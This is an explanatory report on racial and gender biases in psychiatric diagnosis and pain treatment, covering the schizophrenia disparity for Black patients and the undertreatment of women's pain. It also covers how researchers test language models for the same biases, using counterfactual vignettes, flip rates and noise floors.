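# Psychiatric diagnostic biases by race and gender, and whether language models reproduce them

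## How psychiatric diagnoses are made and what bias in them means

Psychiatric diagnostic bias is a difference in diagnosis caused by who a patient is, such as their race or gender, rather than by their symptoms or true illness. Researchers have reported that clinicians diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients and give them antisocial and disruptive labels. They have also reported that clinicians undertreat women's pain, miss attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in women, and miss anorexia in men and in Black, Latino and Asian patients. Other reported patterns are a readiness to blame physical complaints on mental illness and uneven diagnosis of depression across race, sex and income. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also answer questions about mental health, and they learned from text produced by the same societies and health systems.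 Experiments can show whether the models share these biases only if the experimenters define bias clearly, which is unusually hard in psychiatry.

### Diagnosis without a laboratory test

Psychiatry has few tests comparable to a blood pressure reading or an X-ray for a fracture. Apart from dementia, most mental disorders have no unequivocal biomarker, meaning a measurable biological sign of the disease, according to *How pharmacology can aid in the diagnosis of mental disorders*. Clinicians instead rely on what patients report about their mood, thoughts and experiences, how patients behave in the room, and any information from relatives or old records. Brain scans and blood tests mostly help to rule out other causes, such as a tumour or a drug.

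The clinician then judges this material against written criteria. In the United States these come from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose fifth edition, the DSM-5, was published in 2013. Much of the world uses the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). A typical entry lists symptoms and sets a minimum number and duration. For a DSM-5 diagnosis of schizophrenia, a person must have at least two of five kinds of symptom for much of a month, and at least one must be delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech. The disturbance as a whole must last six months and interfere with work, relationships or self-care.

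Clinicians applying rules like these still have to decide whether a belief is a delusion, or whether sadness is severe enough to count. When the DSM-5 was new, field tests checked its reliability, which is roughly whether two clinicians who see the same patient reach the same diagnosis. Reliability varied a good deal between disorders, and for major depression and generalised anxiety, two of the most common, it was in the questionable or unacceptable range, according to *Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via machine learning*.

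Clinicians also have to choose between disorders with similar symptoms. A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and the process of narrowing that list. Someone who hears voices may have schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression with psychotic features, or a reaction to a drug. A teenager who has stopped eating and lost weight may have anorexia, or may be depressed and have no appetite. Sometimes the symptoms point clearly to one disorder. When they don't, the patient's race or gender can have more influence on the diagnosis.

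### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a difference between groups in how often clinicians give a diagnosis or treatment, whatever its cause. *Urgent-care antibiotic prescribing* defines disparities as differences that may or may not be clinically justified. According to *Disparities in the Clinical Encounter*, the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, used the word only for the difference that remains after researchers have accounted for other factors. The broader definition has the advantage of leaving the cause open until someone has investigated it.

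Calling a diagnosis biased is a claim about its cause. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* defines bias as a clinician's implicit or explicit belief about a patient, drawn from the patient's social characteristics, that prevents an impartial decision. That definition is hard to check in people and awkward to apply to software. It is easier to define diagnostic bias by its effect. A diagnosis is biased if it would have been different for someone of another race or gender with the same symptoms and the same illness.

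A disparity in diagnosis rates can come from real differences in illness, differences in who reaches care, criteria that fit some groups badly, or clinicians' judgement. These can all operate at once, and the raw difference in rates does not show how much each contributes.

Some conditions are more common in one group than another. *Using the tools of genetic epidemiology to understand sex differences* notes that depressive symptoms are about equally common in boys and girls during childhood, and that the nearly twofold excess among women appears only after puberty. Diagnosticians' bias alone can't easily explain a pattern so closely tied to age, though social expectations of girls change at the same age. A condition's base rate is its frequency in a group, before anything is known about the individual. If base rates differ between groups, equal diagnosis rates would themselves reflect diagnostic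 error.

Diagnosis rates also depend on who reaches care, and the clearest numbers are for ADHD. *Sex Bias in the Clinical Diagnosis of ADHD* (Salehpour and Gonzalez-Lima, 2026) reports that among children referred to clinics, boys with ADHD outnumber girls by about four to one. In community samples, which include children nobody has referred, the ratio is between 2.4 and 3.2 to one. Part of the excess in clinics therefore probably comes from referral, since a boy who disrupts a class is more likely to be referred than a girl who quietly fails to pay attention. *Where Sex Meets Gender* observes that more women than men seek help for mental health problems in general, so women can be overrepresented among people in care.

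The criteria themselves may fit one group better than another. Girls and women made up only 21% of the sample in the field trials behind the ADHD criteria in the DSM's fourth edition. *Psychiatric Disorder Criteria and their Application to Research in Different Racial Groups* describes the DSM and ICD criteria as drawn from the experience of mostly white psychiatrists with mostly white patients. An unrepresentative sample creates a risk of poor fit but doesn't prove it. For ADHD, the evidence is mixed. Salehpour and Gonzalez-Lima found that most of the listed symptoms work similarly in both sexes, with a few exceptions, and concluded that broadly rewriting the list is not yet justified.

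Diagnosis also depends on the clinician's judgement. *The weaponization of medicine* describes a hypothetical patient who talks of "people out to get me". A White psychologist takes the remark for a paranoid delusion, which counts towards a diagnosis of schizophrenia, but a Black psychologist may find it reasonable because police have stopped the patient seven times in a month. Structured interviews use fixed questions and scoring rules partly to limit this discretion.

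Strictly speaking, only this last source is diagnostic bias. Poorly fitting criteria and unequal referral can each leave an illness unrecognised even when no clinician has judged unfairly. They may harm the patient just as much, but they require different remedies and different experiments to detect.

### Where a language model's answers matter

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions. The model acquires its psychiatric knowledge by learning associations between words, and these may include associations between groups of people and particular diagnoses.

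One setting where this matters is the clinic. A model there can summarise notes, suggest diagnoses or help sort patients by urgency. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of five models for gender bias, reports that hospitals are already piloting models for emergency triage, which applies to more than 150 million US visits a year. A professional can overrule a bad suggestion, but a busy one may not, especially if the suggestion matches a bias they already have.

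No such check exists when people describe their own symptoms to a chatbot. The answer may decide whether they look for help, so a biased chatbot could change who reaches a clinician. Partly with this use in mind, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested models that the public commonly uses for health questions, including free and cheaper versions, rather than the most capable systems.

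Trainees also use language models as simulated patients to practise interviewing, and researchers use them to try out a study before recruiting anyone. The risk is that the simulated patients will be stereotypes. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and drinking while taking on 120 group identities. Demographic factors accounted for 70.3% of the variance in the average scores, and the choice of model for 1.5%. Real groups also differ, so a strong effect of identity is an error only to the extent that the simulated scores differ from those of the actual population. Trainees who learned from badly simulated patients would learn false base rates.

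### How researchers test a model for bias

Most tests start from a vignette, a short written patient case that a clinician or a model judges. A counterfactual pair is two copies of one vignette that differ only in the patient's stated or implied identity. Researchers can give a model the same case with the patient described as a Black woman and then as a White man, which is impossible with a real patient. McCalla and colleagues kept the clinical text of each pair identical and changed only an introductory description of the patient. If the answers differ consistently, the change of identity caused the difference, but the pair does not show why the model responded to it.

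This design isolates judgement. Because both copies contain the same symptoms, a pair cannot reveal whether diagnostic criteria miss how an illness appears in one group, or whether a referral system never sends some patients to a clinic. One objection is that if a condition really is more common in one group, a clinician or model that takes this into account is not obviously wrong. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in its audit protocol by specifying beforehand which differences have a clinical defence and excluding those combinations from any claim of bias.

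A prompt can give a model an explicit cue to a person's identity, such as "a Black woman", or an implicit one, such as a name, a pronoun or a way of writing. Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that developers train models to respond carefully to race and sex, so a label may trigger a guarded answer that a name would not. They used two names for each group because a single name can carry associations unrelated to race.

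The simplest result to report is the flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the model's answer changes. Many models also change their answers when the identical prompt is run again, so the flip rate means little until it is compared with the rate of these changes, called the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor for six models on clinical decisions such as admission and opioid prescribing, and found values from 2.5% to 23.7%. A 10% flip rate would be alarming if the model's floor were 2.5%, but unremarkable if it were 23.7%. In the *EQUITRIAGE* audit, one Google model, Gemini-3-Flash, changed its urgency rating in 11.7% of pairs when only the patient's gender and first name changed, against a floor of 0.4%, so randomness cannot explain the result.

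A flip rate close to the floor does not rule out bias. For yes-or-no answers, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a real effect raises the expected flip rate above the average floor of the two versions by only the square of the effect's size. If changing the patient's race makes a diagnosis 10 percentage points more likely, the expected flip rate rises by only 1 percentage point (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is hard to distinguish from noise.

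A flip rate also doesn't show which way a model's answers change, so researchers have to count the changes in each direction. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Nemotron-3-Super had the most flips, changing its answer in 43.8% of pairs, but it gave the less urgent rating to the female and male versions almost equally often. Such a model is inconsistent about gender but not much biased against either one.

Researchers often express the size of a directional difference as an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Suppose that 20% of one group and 38% of another receive a diagnosis. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the first group and 38 to 62, or about 0.61, in the second. Dividing the larger by the smaller gives an odds ratio of about 2.5, where 1 would mean no difference. The ratio of the rates is only 1.9, and the two ratios are easy to confuse when an outcome is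 common. McCalla and colleagues write that the models were "over 6 times more likely" to diagnose depression in Black patients than in White ones, based on an odds ratio of 6.09, adjusted for other characteristics. The observed rates were 62% and 24.8%, so the models diagnosed depression 2.5 times as often in Black patients, which is still a large difference.

Showing that a model is *not* biased takes a different kind of statistics. A non-significant result means only that the data do not provide strong evidence of a difference, and a small or noisy study will often produce one even when a difference exists. An equivalence test checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore. Researchers first set a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then test two hypotheses: that the true difference exceeds the margin in one direction, and that it exceeds it in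 the other. They can conclude equivalence only if the data reject both. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) illustrates this with the heart rates of two small groups. The difference is not significant, but the data also cannot rule out a gap of more than three beats a minute, so the comparison is inconclusive. With many more measurements, the same test can establish equivalence within that margin. The choice of margin is a judgement about what matters to patients, and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends making it in advance.

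To tell whether a model repeats a human bias, researchers also need a clinical baseline, such as expert diagnoses, clinicians' answers to the same vignettes, or survey data. The comparison has three possible results. The model's error may run in the same direction as the human one, whether it is smaller or larger. It may run in the opposite direction, as when clinicians give a diagnosis too often to one group and the model gives it too rarely. Or the tests may detect no difference, a result that includes both models that passed an equivalence test and models whose tests were too imprecise to tell. An error in the opposite direction does not cancel the human one, because a patient who consults both a doctor and a chatbot can get a wrong answer from each.

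## Schizophrenia diagnoses of Black patients

Clinicians in the United States diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black people than in White people. Few researchers doubt this disparity, but they disagree about how much of it is diagnostic bias. Much of the disagreement concerns mood disorders, which include depression and bipolar disorder. Severe mood disorders can cause psychotic symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, so clinicians are supposed to rule them out before diagnosing schizophrenia. If they do this less carefully for Black patients, they will wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in some who have a mood disorder. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (Gara and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can harm patients. Mood disorders usually have a better outlook and need different treatment, and antipsychotic drugs can cause weight gain, diabetes and movement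 disorders.

### The size of the disparity

*Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) combined 41 sets of US results from unstructured assessments and 14 from structured interviews. Overall, the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black people as for White people (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 3.66). The disparity had been stable for three decades, though its size varied widely between studies.

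If clinicians' loose judgement creates the disparity, structured interviews should shrink it, because they fix the questions and scoring rules. The odds ratio was 2.43 with unstructured assessments and 1.77 with structured interviews, but the difference was not statistically significant. Olbert and colleagues thought that structure might still have a small effect. Even if the drop is real, about half of the excess odds remain.

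One possible reason is that schizophrenia really is more common among Black Americans. Another is that structured interviews are also open to bias, because the interviewer still has to judge whether an answer describes a delusion.

*Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* (van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, 2024) pooled 19 comparisons of Black and White people and found an odds ratio of 2.07. Seven of the reviewed studies compared the two groups using research instruments instead of clinical diagnoses, and all seven found higher rates in Black people. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between Latino and White people. It rated most of the studies as having a substantial risk of bias, meaning design flaws that could distort their results.

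In some hospital data, Black patients are overrepresented among schizophrenia diagnoses and underrepresented among mood disorder diagnoses. A mid-1990s review by Neighbors, *The (Mis)Diagnosis of Mental Disorder in African Americans*, cites a 1994 study of a whole mental health system in which Black patients made up 30% of all inpatients, 48% of those diagnosed with schizophrenia and 18% of those diagnosed with a mood disorder. Clinicians could have mistaken mood disorders for schizophrenia, but the figures could also arise if schizophrenia was more common and mood disorders less common among Black people, or if Black people with mood disorders seldom reached hospital.

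### A history of racial diagnoses

American doctors gave Black people psychiatric labels for political reasons long before researchers measured disparities in diagnosis. *The weaponization of medicine* describes how Samuel Cartwright, a physician in the slave-owning South, invented "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. Before the 1960s, popular media associated schizophrenia less often with Black people than with White women who had broken down under the strain of being mothers and homemakers.

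In *The Protest Psychosis* (2010), the psychiatrist Jonathan Metzl argues that during the 1960s doctors at Ionia State Hospital in Michigan came to diagnose schizophrenia disproportionately in African Americans because of their support for civil rights. The second edition of the DSM, published in 1968, made this easier by adding hostility and aggression to the signs of the disorder. One hospital's history is not enough to determine how much of today's disparity comes from that period. The American Psychiatric Association has since rewritten the criteria several times, but later criteria did not remove the disparity. Neighbors describes a 1993 study in which an ethnically diverse clinical staff applied the criteria of the late 1980s to the charts of 173 psychotic patients and were still significantly more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in the Black patients.

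### Evidence that clinicians judge Black patients differently

The most direct evidence comes from vignette experiments. In 1988, Loring and Powell gave 290 Black and White psychiatrists a vignette describing clear schizophrenia together with dependent personality disorder, a lasting pattern of excessive reliance on other people. They varied the patient's race and sex, and told some psychiatrists neither. According to Neighbors, the psychiatrists were most often correct when they did not know the patient's race or sex. They gave Black patients more severe diagnoses, and both Black and White psychiatrists chose paranoid schizophrenia more often for Black patients.

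The experiment is good evidence that race can change a diagnosis, and it suggests that hiring more Black psychiatrists would not be enough to prevent this. But the patient in the vignette had schizophrenia, so although psychiatrists chose a more severe form of the illness for Black patients, the experiment doesn't show that they mistake depression or bipolar disorder for schizophrenia.

In a second experiment, in 1992, Littlewood gave 342 health professionals a case written to fit six common diagnoses equally well. One version said that the patient was born locally, and the other that he was born locally to Jamaican parents. The change made no difference to the diagnosis. Stereotypes should influence diagnosis most when a case is ambiguous, so the result counts against the idea that clinicians' bias is strong and universal. However, mentioning Jamaican parents is a weaker cue than stating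 the patient's race, and both experiments are more than thirty years old.

Later studies examined real patients. Gara and colleagues describe one by Strakowski's research group of 79 people whom a consensus of experts had diagnosed with mood disorders. Assessors held structured interviews with the patients in person, and expert diagnosticians then read transcripts with every clue to race removed. The assessors were significantly more likely to diagnose a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder (schizophrenia or a closely related condition). They also recorded more first-rank symptoms, such as hearing voices comment on one's actions, in Black patients than in White ones, but the blinded experts did not. Psychiatrists have traditionally regarded these symptoms as typical of schizophrenia.

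Besides concealing race, a transcript omits tone of voice, facial expression and movement, which help clinicians judge whether someone is psychotic. White patients' transcripts omit these cues too, so their absence could explain the racial difference only if the two groups behaved differently in the interviews. The sample was small, but the study comes closer than the vignette experiments to showing the suspected error, because these patients had mood disorders and clinicians' knowledge of their race was associated with a shift towards diagnosing schizophrenia.

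A larger study assessed 610 patients at six US sites, again with and without knowledge of race. Diagnoses differed by race across different types of assessment. Healio's *Schizophrenia diagnoses confounded by race* (2012) reports an odds ratio of 2.5 for broadly defined schizophrenia (interval 1.4 to 4.5). Blinded experts rated Black and White patients as about equally depressed and equally manic. The researchers concluded that clinicians give psychotic symptoms too much weight in Black patients and so overlook equally severe mood disorders. The effect did not extend to Latino patients.

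The study rated Black patients' hallucinations and delusions as more severe, which gave clinicians a legitimate reason to consider schizophrenia more often. Equal mood symptoms should still have prompted them to consider a mood disorder. Whether the additional diagnoses were wrong depends on details such as timing. If a patient's hallucinations appear only during episodes of depression or mania, the diagnosis should be a mood disorder, however severe the hallucinations are.

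Clinicians also have to notice mood symptoms before they can weigh them. In another study, Strakowski and colleagues compared ordinary clinical assessments with structured interviews of the same patients. The clinical assessments of Black patients more often left out mood symptoms recorded in the structured interviews.

Gara and colleagues looked for signs of the same omission in outpatient clinics in New Jersey. The clinics had to screen all new patients with a nine-item depression questionnaire, and neither patients nor clinicians knew the answers would be used to study race. The researchers counted a screen as positive only at scores that normally indicate moderately severe or severe depression. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients (19%) screened positive, compared with 2 of 80 White patients (3%). The difference remained after adjustment for age and gender.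 Among patients with schizoaffective disorder, which by definition combines psychosis with mood episodes, 13% of Black patients and 10% of White patients screened positive, which was not a significant difference.

These results fit the idea that clinicians miss depression in Black patients, but they rest on ten positive screens. The researchers say that only half to two-thirds of people who score this high have major depression. Some of the patients may also have had both schizophrenia and depression. In these clinics, 7.2% of Black patients and 7.6% of White patients had a schizophrenia diagnosis, so there was no overall disparity for missed depression to explain.

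These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much missed depression could matter elsewhere. If everyone who screened positive for depression had been wrongly diagnosed with schizophrenia, removing them would cut schizophrenia diagnoses by 19% among Black patients and 3% among White patients. If the same proportions held where Black patients were diagnosed at 2.4 times the rate of White patients, the ratio would fall to about 2.0. This may underestimate the effect of missed mood disorders, because the questionnaire asks about current depression and would miss someone with bipolar disorder who was manic or between episodes.

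Distrust between clinician and patient may also affect the diagnosis. Eack, Bahorik and colleagues (2012), in *Interviewer-Perceived Honesty as a Mediator of Racial Disparities*, reanalysed data on 215 Black and 537 White psychiatric inpatients from a 1995 study of violence risk. Research interviewers using structured assessments diagnosed schizophrenia in 45% of the Black patients and 19% of the White ones. The interviewers also recorded whether each patient seemed to be answering honestly. Social background and symptoms explained only a modest part of the disparity. Adjusting for perceived honesty reduced the disparity substantially, and no other factor tested had as consistent an effect.

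An interviewer who thinks a patient is hiding something may assume the patient has more symptoms than they admit. Interviewers' racial distrust could affect diagnosis in this way, which would help explain why structured interviews don't remove the disparity. Schizophrenia could also cause the apparent dishonesty, because paranoia makes people guarded. Or Black patients may hold back because they have reason to distrust a mostly White profession, and interviewers may notice their reserve but misunderstand it. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

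### Evidence that bias is not the only cause

In *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits*, Bazargan-Hejazi, Shirazi and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,155 visits to doctors' offices across the US between 2010 and 2015 by people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or unspecified psychosis. Depression was present in 27.8% of the Black patients and 25.0% of the White patients, but the difference was not significant. The researchers took this to mean that doctors were not overdiagnosing these disorders in depressed Black patients.

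The survey was poorly suited to testing that idea. The doctor's office recorded depression by ticking a box, so any depression the doctor failed to notice would have gone unrecorded. In the New Jersey study, patients answered the questions themselves, which may be why the two studies' results differ.

Another result from the office survey points towards misdiagnosis. Within this group of patients, Black patients had 1.94 times White patients' odds of being diagnosed with schizophrenia, but only 0.42 times their odds of being diagnosed with schizoaffective disorder. Doctors who gave less weight to mood symptoms in Black patients would produce this pattern, since mood episodes distinguish schizoaffective disorder from schizophrenia. A real difference between the groups could also produce it, and the survey includes no second opinions that could settle the question.

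The stronger evidence against a pure bias explanation comes from research outside clinics. *Neighborhood social vulnerability and racial disparities in schizophrenia spectrum disorder prevalence* (Anglin, Olfson and colleagues, 2025) used a national sample of 4,764 US adults living in households. Clinicians gave each participant a structured interview, whether or not they had ever sought treatment, and diagnosed a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder in 4.1% of Black participants and 1.2% of White participants. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds ratio was 3.49. Unequal referral cannot easily explain a difference in a household sample, but bias in the interviewers' judgement still could.

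Anglin and colleagues then adjusted for the social vulnerability of each person's neighbourhood, a composite score covering five kinds of social disadvantage. The odds ratio fell to 2.49, which is still large but no longer statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 9.90, so the data are compatible with anything from lower odds among Black people to odds almost ten times as high. Neighbourhood conditions may account for part of the difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to show how much.

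A household sample also leaves out people in institutions. The wider survey this sample came from included prisons, homeless shelters and state psychiatric hospitals. An analysis of that larger group, described in UChicago Medicine's *Social vulnerability linked with mental health and substance use disorders*, also found more schizophrenia-spectrum disorder among socially vulnerable people.

Research in Britain, which has a different history and health system, has found a similar racial difference. Gara and colleagues cite a review of English studies from 1950 to 2013 on the incidence of psychotic disorders, the rate at which new cases appear in a population. Incidence was higher among Black Caribbean-born migrants than among White English people, and the difference had persisted for more than 60 years. It seems unlikely that one diagnostic habit would have survived so many changes in criteria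 and personnel. Still, every case in an incidence study depends on someone's diagnosis, so high incidence does not rule out bias.

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on diagnoses by asking the public about psychotic experiences, such as hearing a voice when nobody is there. Van der Ven and colleagues report that in national surveys of 16,423 people, 15.3% of Black and 9.7% of White respondents had had such experiences. They argue that diagnostic bias alone cannot explain racial differences that also appear in people who have no diagnosis. That seems right, but the average difference across the studies they pooled was small, a tenth of a standard deviation. The questions may also measure different things in the two groups. On one screening questionnaire, Black people who were not at high risk of psychosis scored at least as high as people who were. Someone who is not close to psychosis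 may still agree that others are watching them if they have often faced discrimination.

Mood disorders may also look different in Black patients. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* (Li, Richards and Goes, 2023) compared 775 Black and 3,648 White people with bipolar I disorder, the form that includes full manic episodes. The Black patients' odds of reporting persecutory hallucinations, such as threatening voices, were 2.45 times as high as the White patients', while their odds of reporting an abnormally elevated mood, the classic sign of mania, were 0.44 times as high. If these differences are real, clinicians who look for elevated mood will miss bipolar disorder more often in Black patients, even if they apply the same standard to everyone. However, the interviewers knew the patients' race, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell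 whether the patients reported different symptoms or the interviewers rated them differently. The Black patients were also much less likely to be taking lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder.

### What misdiagnosis, adversity and referral can each explain

A fairly modest rate of misdiagnosis could produce the whole disparity seen in clinics. In a hypothetical clinic, 10% of Black patients and 10% of White patients have schizophrenia, and half of each group has a mood disorder. If clinicians mistook 22% of the Black patients' mood disorders for schizophrenia and got every other diagnosis right, they would diagnose schizophrenia in 21% of the Black patients and 10% of the White patients, an odds ratio of 2.4. The disparity would be as large as the one that Olbert and colleagues found, even though most of the clinicians' decisions would be correct.

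Misdiagnosis also explains why diagnoses changed when experts could not tell the patient's race. It explains the household survey results less well. The survey's interviewers worked for researchers, used a structured interview and made no treatment decisions, yet they found a difference at least as large as in the clinical studies. They would have to have been badly biased for misdiagnosis to account for the whole difference.

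Social adversity can explain a difference in illness itself, which would appear in households as well as hospitals. Gara and colleagues mention one proposed mechanism, in which poverty, discrimination and repeated humiliation make part of the brain's dopamine system more active. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and most antipsychotic drugs block its effects. In the Psychiatric Times interview *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2026), Mark Olfson, who worked on the household survey, suggests that mothers in poor neighbourhoods may have more complications around birth because of stress, pollution or inadequate prenatal care, and that these could raise a child's later risk of psychosis. Both mechanisms are still hypotheses, and neither would explain why clinicians leave mood symptoms out of Black patients' records.

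Referral may also play a part. *The weaponization of medicine* reports that Black people with early psychosis often enter the medical system through contact with the police. If Black people with mild depression stay away from psychiatric services while police bring in those in a psychotic crisis, a hospital will see a high proportion of schizophrenia among its Black patients, and its clinicians may come to expect it. Referral can therefore distort comparisons within hospitals, but it cannot be the main cause everywhere, because van der Ven and colleagues found raised odds in outpatient as well as inpatient studies. They also cite a study that followed children from their mothers' prenatal care, long before anyone could have referred them for psychosis. The Black children were more than twice as likely to receive a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis in their lifetime.

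The most plausible conclusion is that Black Americans face both a higher risk of psychotic illness and a higher risk that clinicians will mistake a mood disorder for schizophrenia. Olfson shares this view, and in the same interview says that neighbourhood inequality may explain a meaningful part of the disparity and warns clinicians against diagnosing schizophrenia too readily in Black patients with mood or trauma symptoms. No study has yet convincingly measured how much each cause contributes to the disparity. Doing so would require a large sample from the general population, interviews by clinicians, and a second diagnosis by experts who could not tell the patient's race.

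### What tests of language models have found

The earliest evidence about language technology concerns word vectors, which came before today's chatbots. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program calculates the numbers from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Researchers measure the similarity between two vectors on a scale from -1 to 1, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

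Straw and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, examined Word2Vec word vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news. They searched a list of psychiatric conditions for the one closest to each of several racial and national labels. The condition closest to "African American" was schizoaffective disorder, which at first sight resembles the pattern in clinicians' diagnoses.

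The evidence is weak, however. The similarity was only 0.18, and a search for the closest term always returns a result, even when no term on the list is close. "English" was closest to schizoaffective disorder, at 0.13, although nobody has proposed that clinicians overdiagnose psychosis in English people. "Black" was closest to bipolar disorder, also at 0.13, which clinicians are thought to miss in Black patients. Straw and Callison-Burch acknowledge that they did not test whether any of these results was statistically significant.

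They also used the vectors to complete analogies. Given "White is to depression as Black is to", the program returned "undergone electroshock therapy", with a similarity of 0.52. This association is unpleasant to find in software that other researchers were using to build mental health tools, but it is not a diagnosis. Word2Vec gives each word a single vector, so "Black" as a racial label has the same vector as the word's other uses. A modern language model interprets each word in context and can process a whole case before answering, so its diagnoses have to be tested directly.

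As of December 2026, there appears to be no sizable counterfactual test that measures whether a current model chooses schizophrenia over a mood disorder more often when the patient is Black, although researchers have long studied this disparity in clinicians' diagnoses. It is therefore unknown whether models share the clinicians' bias, have the opposite bias, or have neither. A model could have learned the association between Black patients and schizophrenia from clinical notes or from the many published papers that report it. Later training could equally have made it underdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, which would harm those who have the illness and need early treatment.

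The human studies offer some guidance on designing such a test. The most important error to test for is diagnosing a mood disorder as schizophrenia, and a vignette of obvious schizophrenia, like Loring and Powell's, would reveal little about it. A better vignette would describe someone with a clear episode of depression or mania who also hears voices, and would state that the voices never occur when the person's mood is normal. The correct diagnosis would then be a mood disorder with psychotic features, whatever the patient's race or the base rate of schizophrenia. Researchers could add versions with less information about when the voices occur, where race could influence the answer more.

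Vignettes that are identical except for the patient's race would miss errors caused by differences in the symptoms patients report. If Li and colleagues are right that Black patients with bipolar disorder report more threatening voices and less elation than White patients, a model trained on textbook descriptions of mania could fail to recognise the disorder in many Black patients. To detect this, researchers would need cases based on the symptoms of real Black and White patients, diagnosed by experts who did not know the patients' race.

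## Undertreatment of women's pain

Clinicians assess pain much as they make psychiatric diagnoses, because no blood test or scan measures how much something hurts. A clinician who believes that women exaggerate can discount a woman's report without contradicting any test result. Many studies have found that women receive less pain relief than men, and some have found that women in pain receive more antidepressants and more referrals to mental health care. Researchers have also tested language models on pain, so the models' answers can be compared with the pattern among clinicians.

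### Pain relief in emergency care

The best-known early account is *The Girl Who Cried Pain*, a 2001 review by Diane Hoffmann and Anita Tarzian. They concluded that women report more pain than men, yet clinicians treat it less aggressively. In one study they drew on, hospital staff treating heart surgery patients gave men painkillers more often and women sedatives more often, as if the women's problem were anxiety.

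Undertreatment means less treatment for the same pain, so the most useful later studies recorded how much pain each patient reported. In 2008, Chen and colleagues followed 981 people who came to an emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Women and men gave similar pain scores, but 60% of the women received pain relief, compared with 67% of the men. Opioids, which are strong painkillers such as morphine, were given to 45% of the women and 56% of the men. Women also waited longer for pain relief. Both male and female doctors were less likely to prescribe pain relief to women, according to *The Importance of Gender-Sensitive Health Care*.

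*Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits et al., 2024) found a similar gap in 21,851 discharge notes from emergency departments in the United States and Israel. Doctors prescribed less pain relief to women than to men, even after the researchers adjusted for pain scores and many features of the patient, the doctor and the department. The gap appeared at every pain score and in every age group, according to King's College London's *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men*. Nurses were also 10% less likely to record a woman's pain score than a man's, and women spent 30 minutes longer in the department.

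Records like these show a disparity but cannot fully explain it. Women may have declined medication more often, or had conditions for which doctors avoid certain drugs, and researchers can adjust only for what staff wrote down. Doctors may also worry more about side effects in women. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*, an analysis of 106,888 air-ambulance missions, lists exaggerated fear of nausea or slowed breathing among the possible causes. Once crews began treatment, women's pain fell about as much as men's. The researchers inferred that the gap arises mainly when crews decide whether to start pain relief and whether to move up to an opioid.

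The size of the gap varies with the setting and the drug. In *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing of Prehospital and Emergency Department Pain*, women waited a median of 76 minutes for pain medication in the emergency department and men waited 57. After adjustment for urgency, first pain score and other factors, women's wait was 13% longer. The adjusted gap was 5% among older adults and 1%, which was not significant, among younger adults. Older patients of both sexes waited longer, so part of the overall gap may be due to the women being older. Before reaching hospital, women and men were about equally likely to get pain relief. *Unequal Relief* found that men with cardiac chest pain had higher odds than women of receiving morphine, but it found no significant difference for fentanyl, another strong opioid. In that setting, doctors may have been choosing a different opioid for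 women rather than withholding opioids.

### How people judge the same pain in men and women

Experiments can show whether a patient's sex changes how clinicians judge their pain. Healio's *Women less likely to be prescribed pain medications* (2024) describes one in which Guzikevits and colleagues gave 109 nurses a scenario about a patient with back pain who rated the pain at 9 out of 10. Only the patient's sex varied. The nurses judged the woman's pain to be less intense than the man's, discounting her own rating more than his, which is bias in the strict sense. The experiment did not test whether the nurses would also treat the patients differently.

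Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in people without medical training, who watched videos of patients with shoulder pain and estimated how much it hurt. The observers underestimated women's pain relative to men's, even after the researchers accounted for how much pain the patients reported and how expressive their faces were. In a second experiment, observers also thought that women would benefit more from psychotherapy and men more from pain medicine.

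These judgements fit wider expectations about how men and women behave when in pain. Samulowitz, Gremyr and colleagues (2018), in *“Brave Men” and “Emotional Women”*, reviewed 77 articles on gender norms and pain. In some of the studies, women received less effective pain relief and fewer opioids than men, but more antidepressants and mental health referrals. Women with chronic pain also said doctors judged them by their appearance. Some felt mistrusted because they looked too healthy to be ill, and others because they did not look good enough. The reviewers were looking for gender bias, so they may have picked up more studies that report bias than studies that looked for it and found none.

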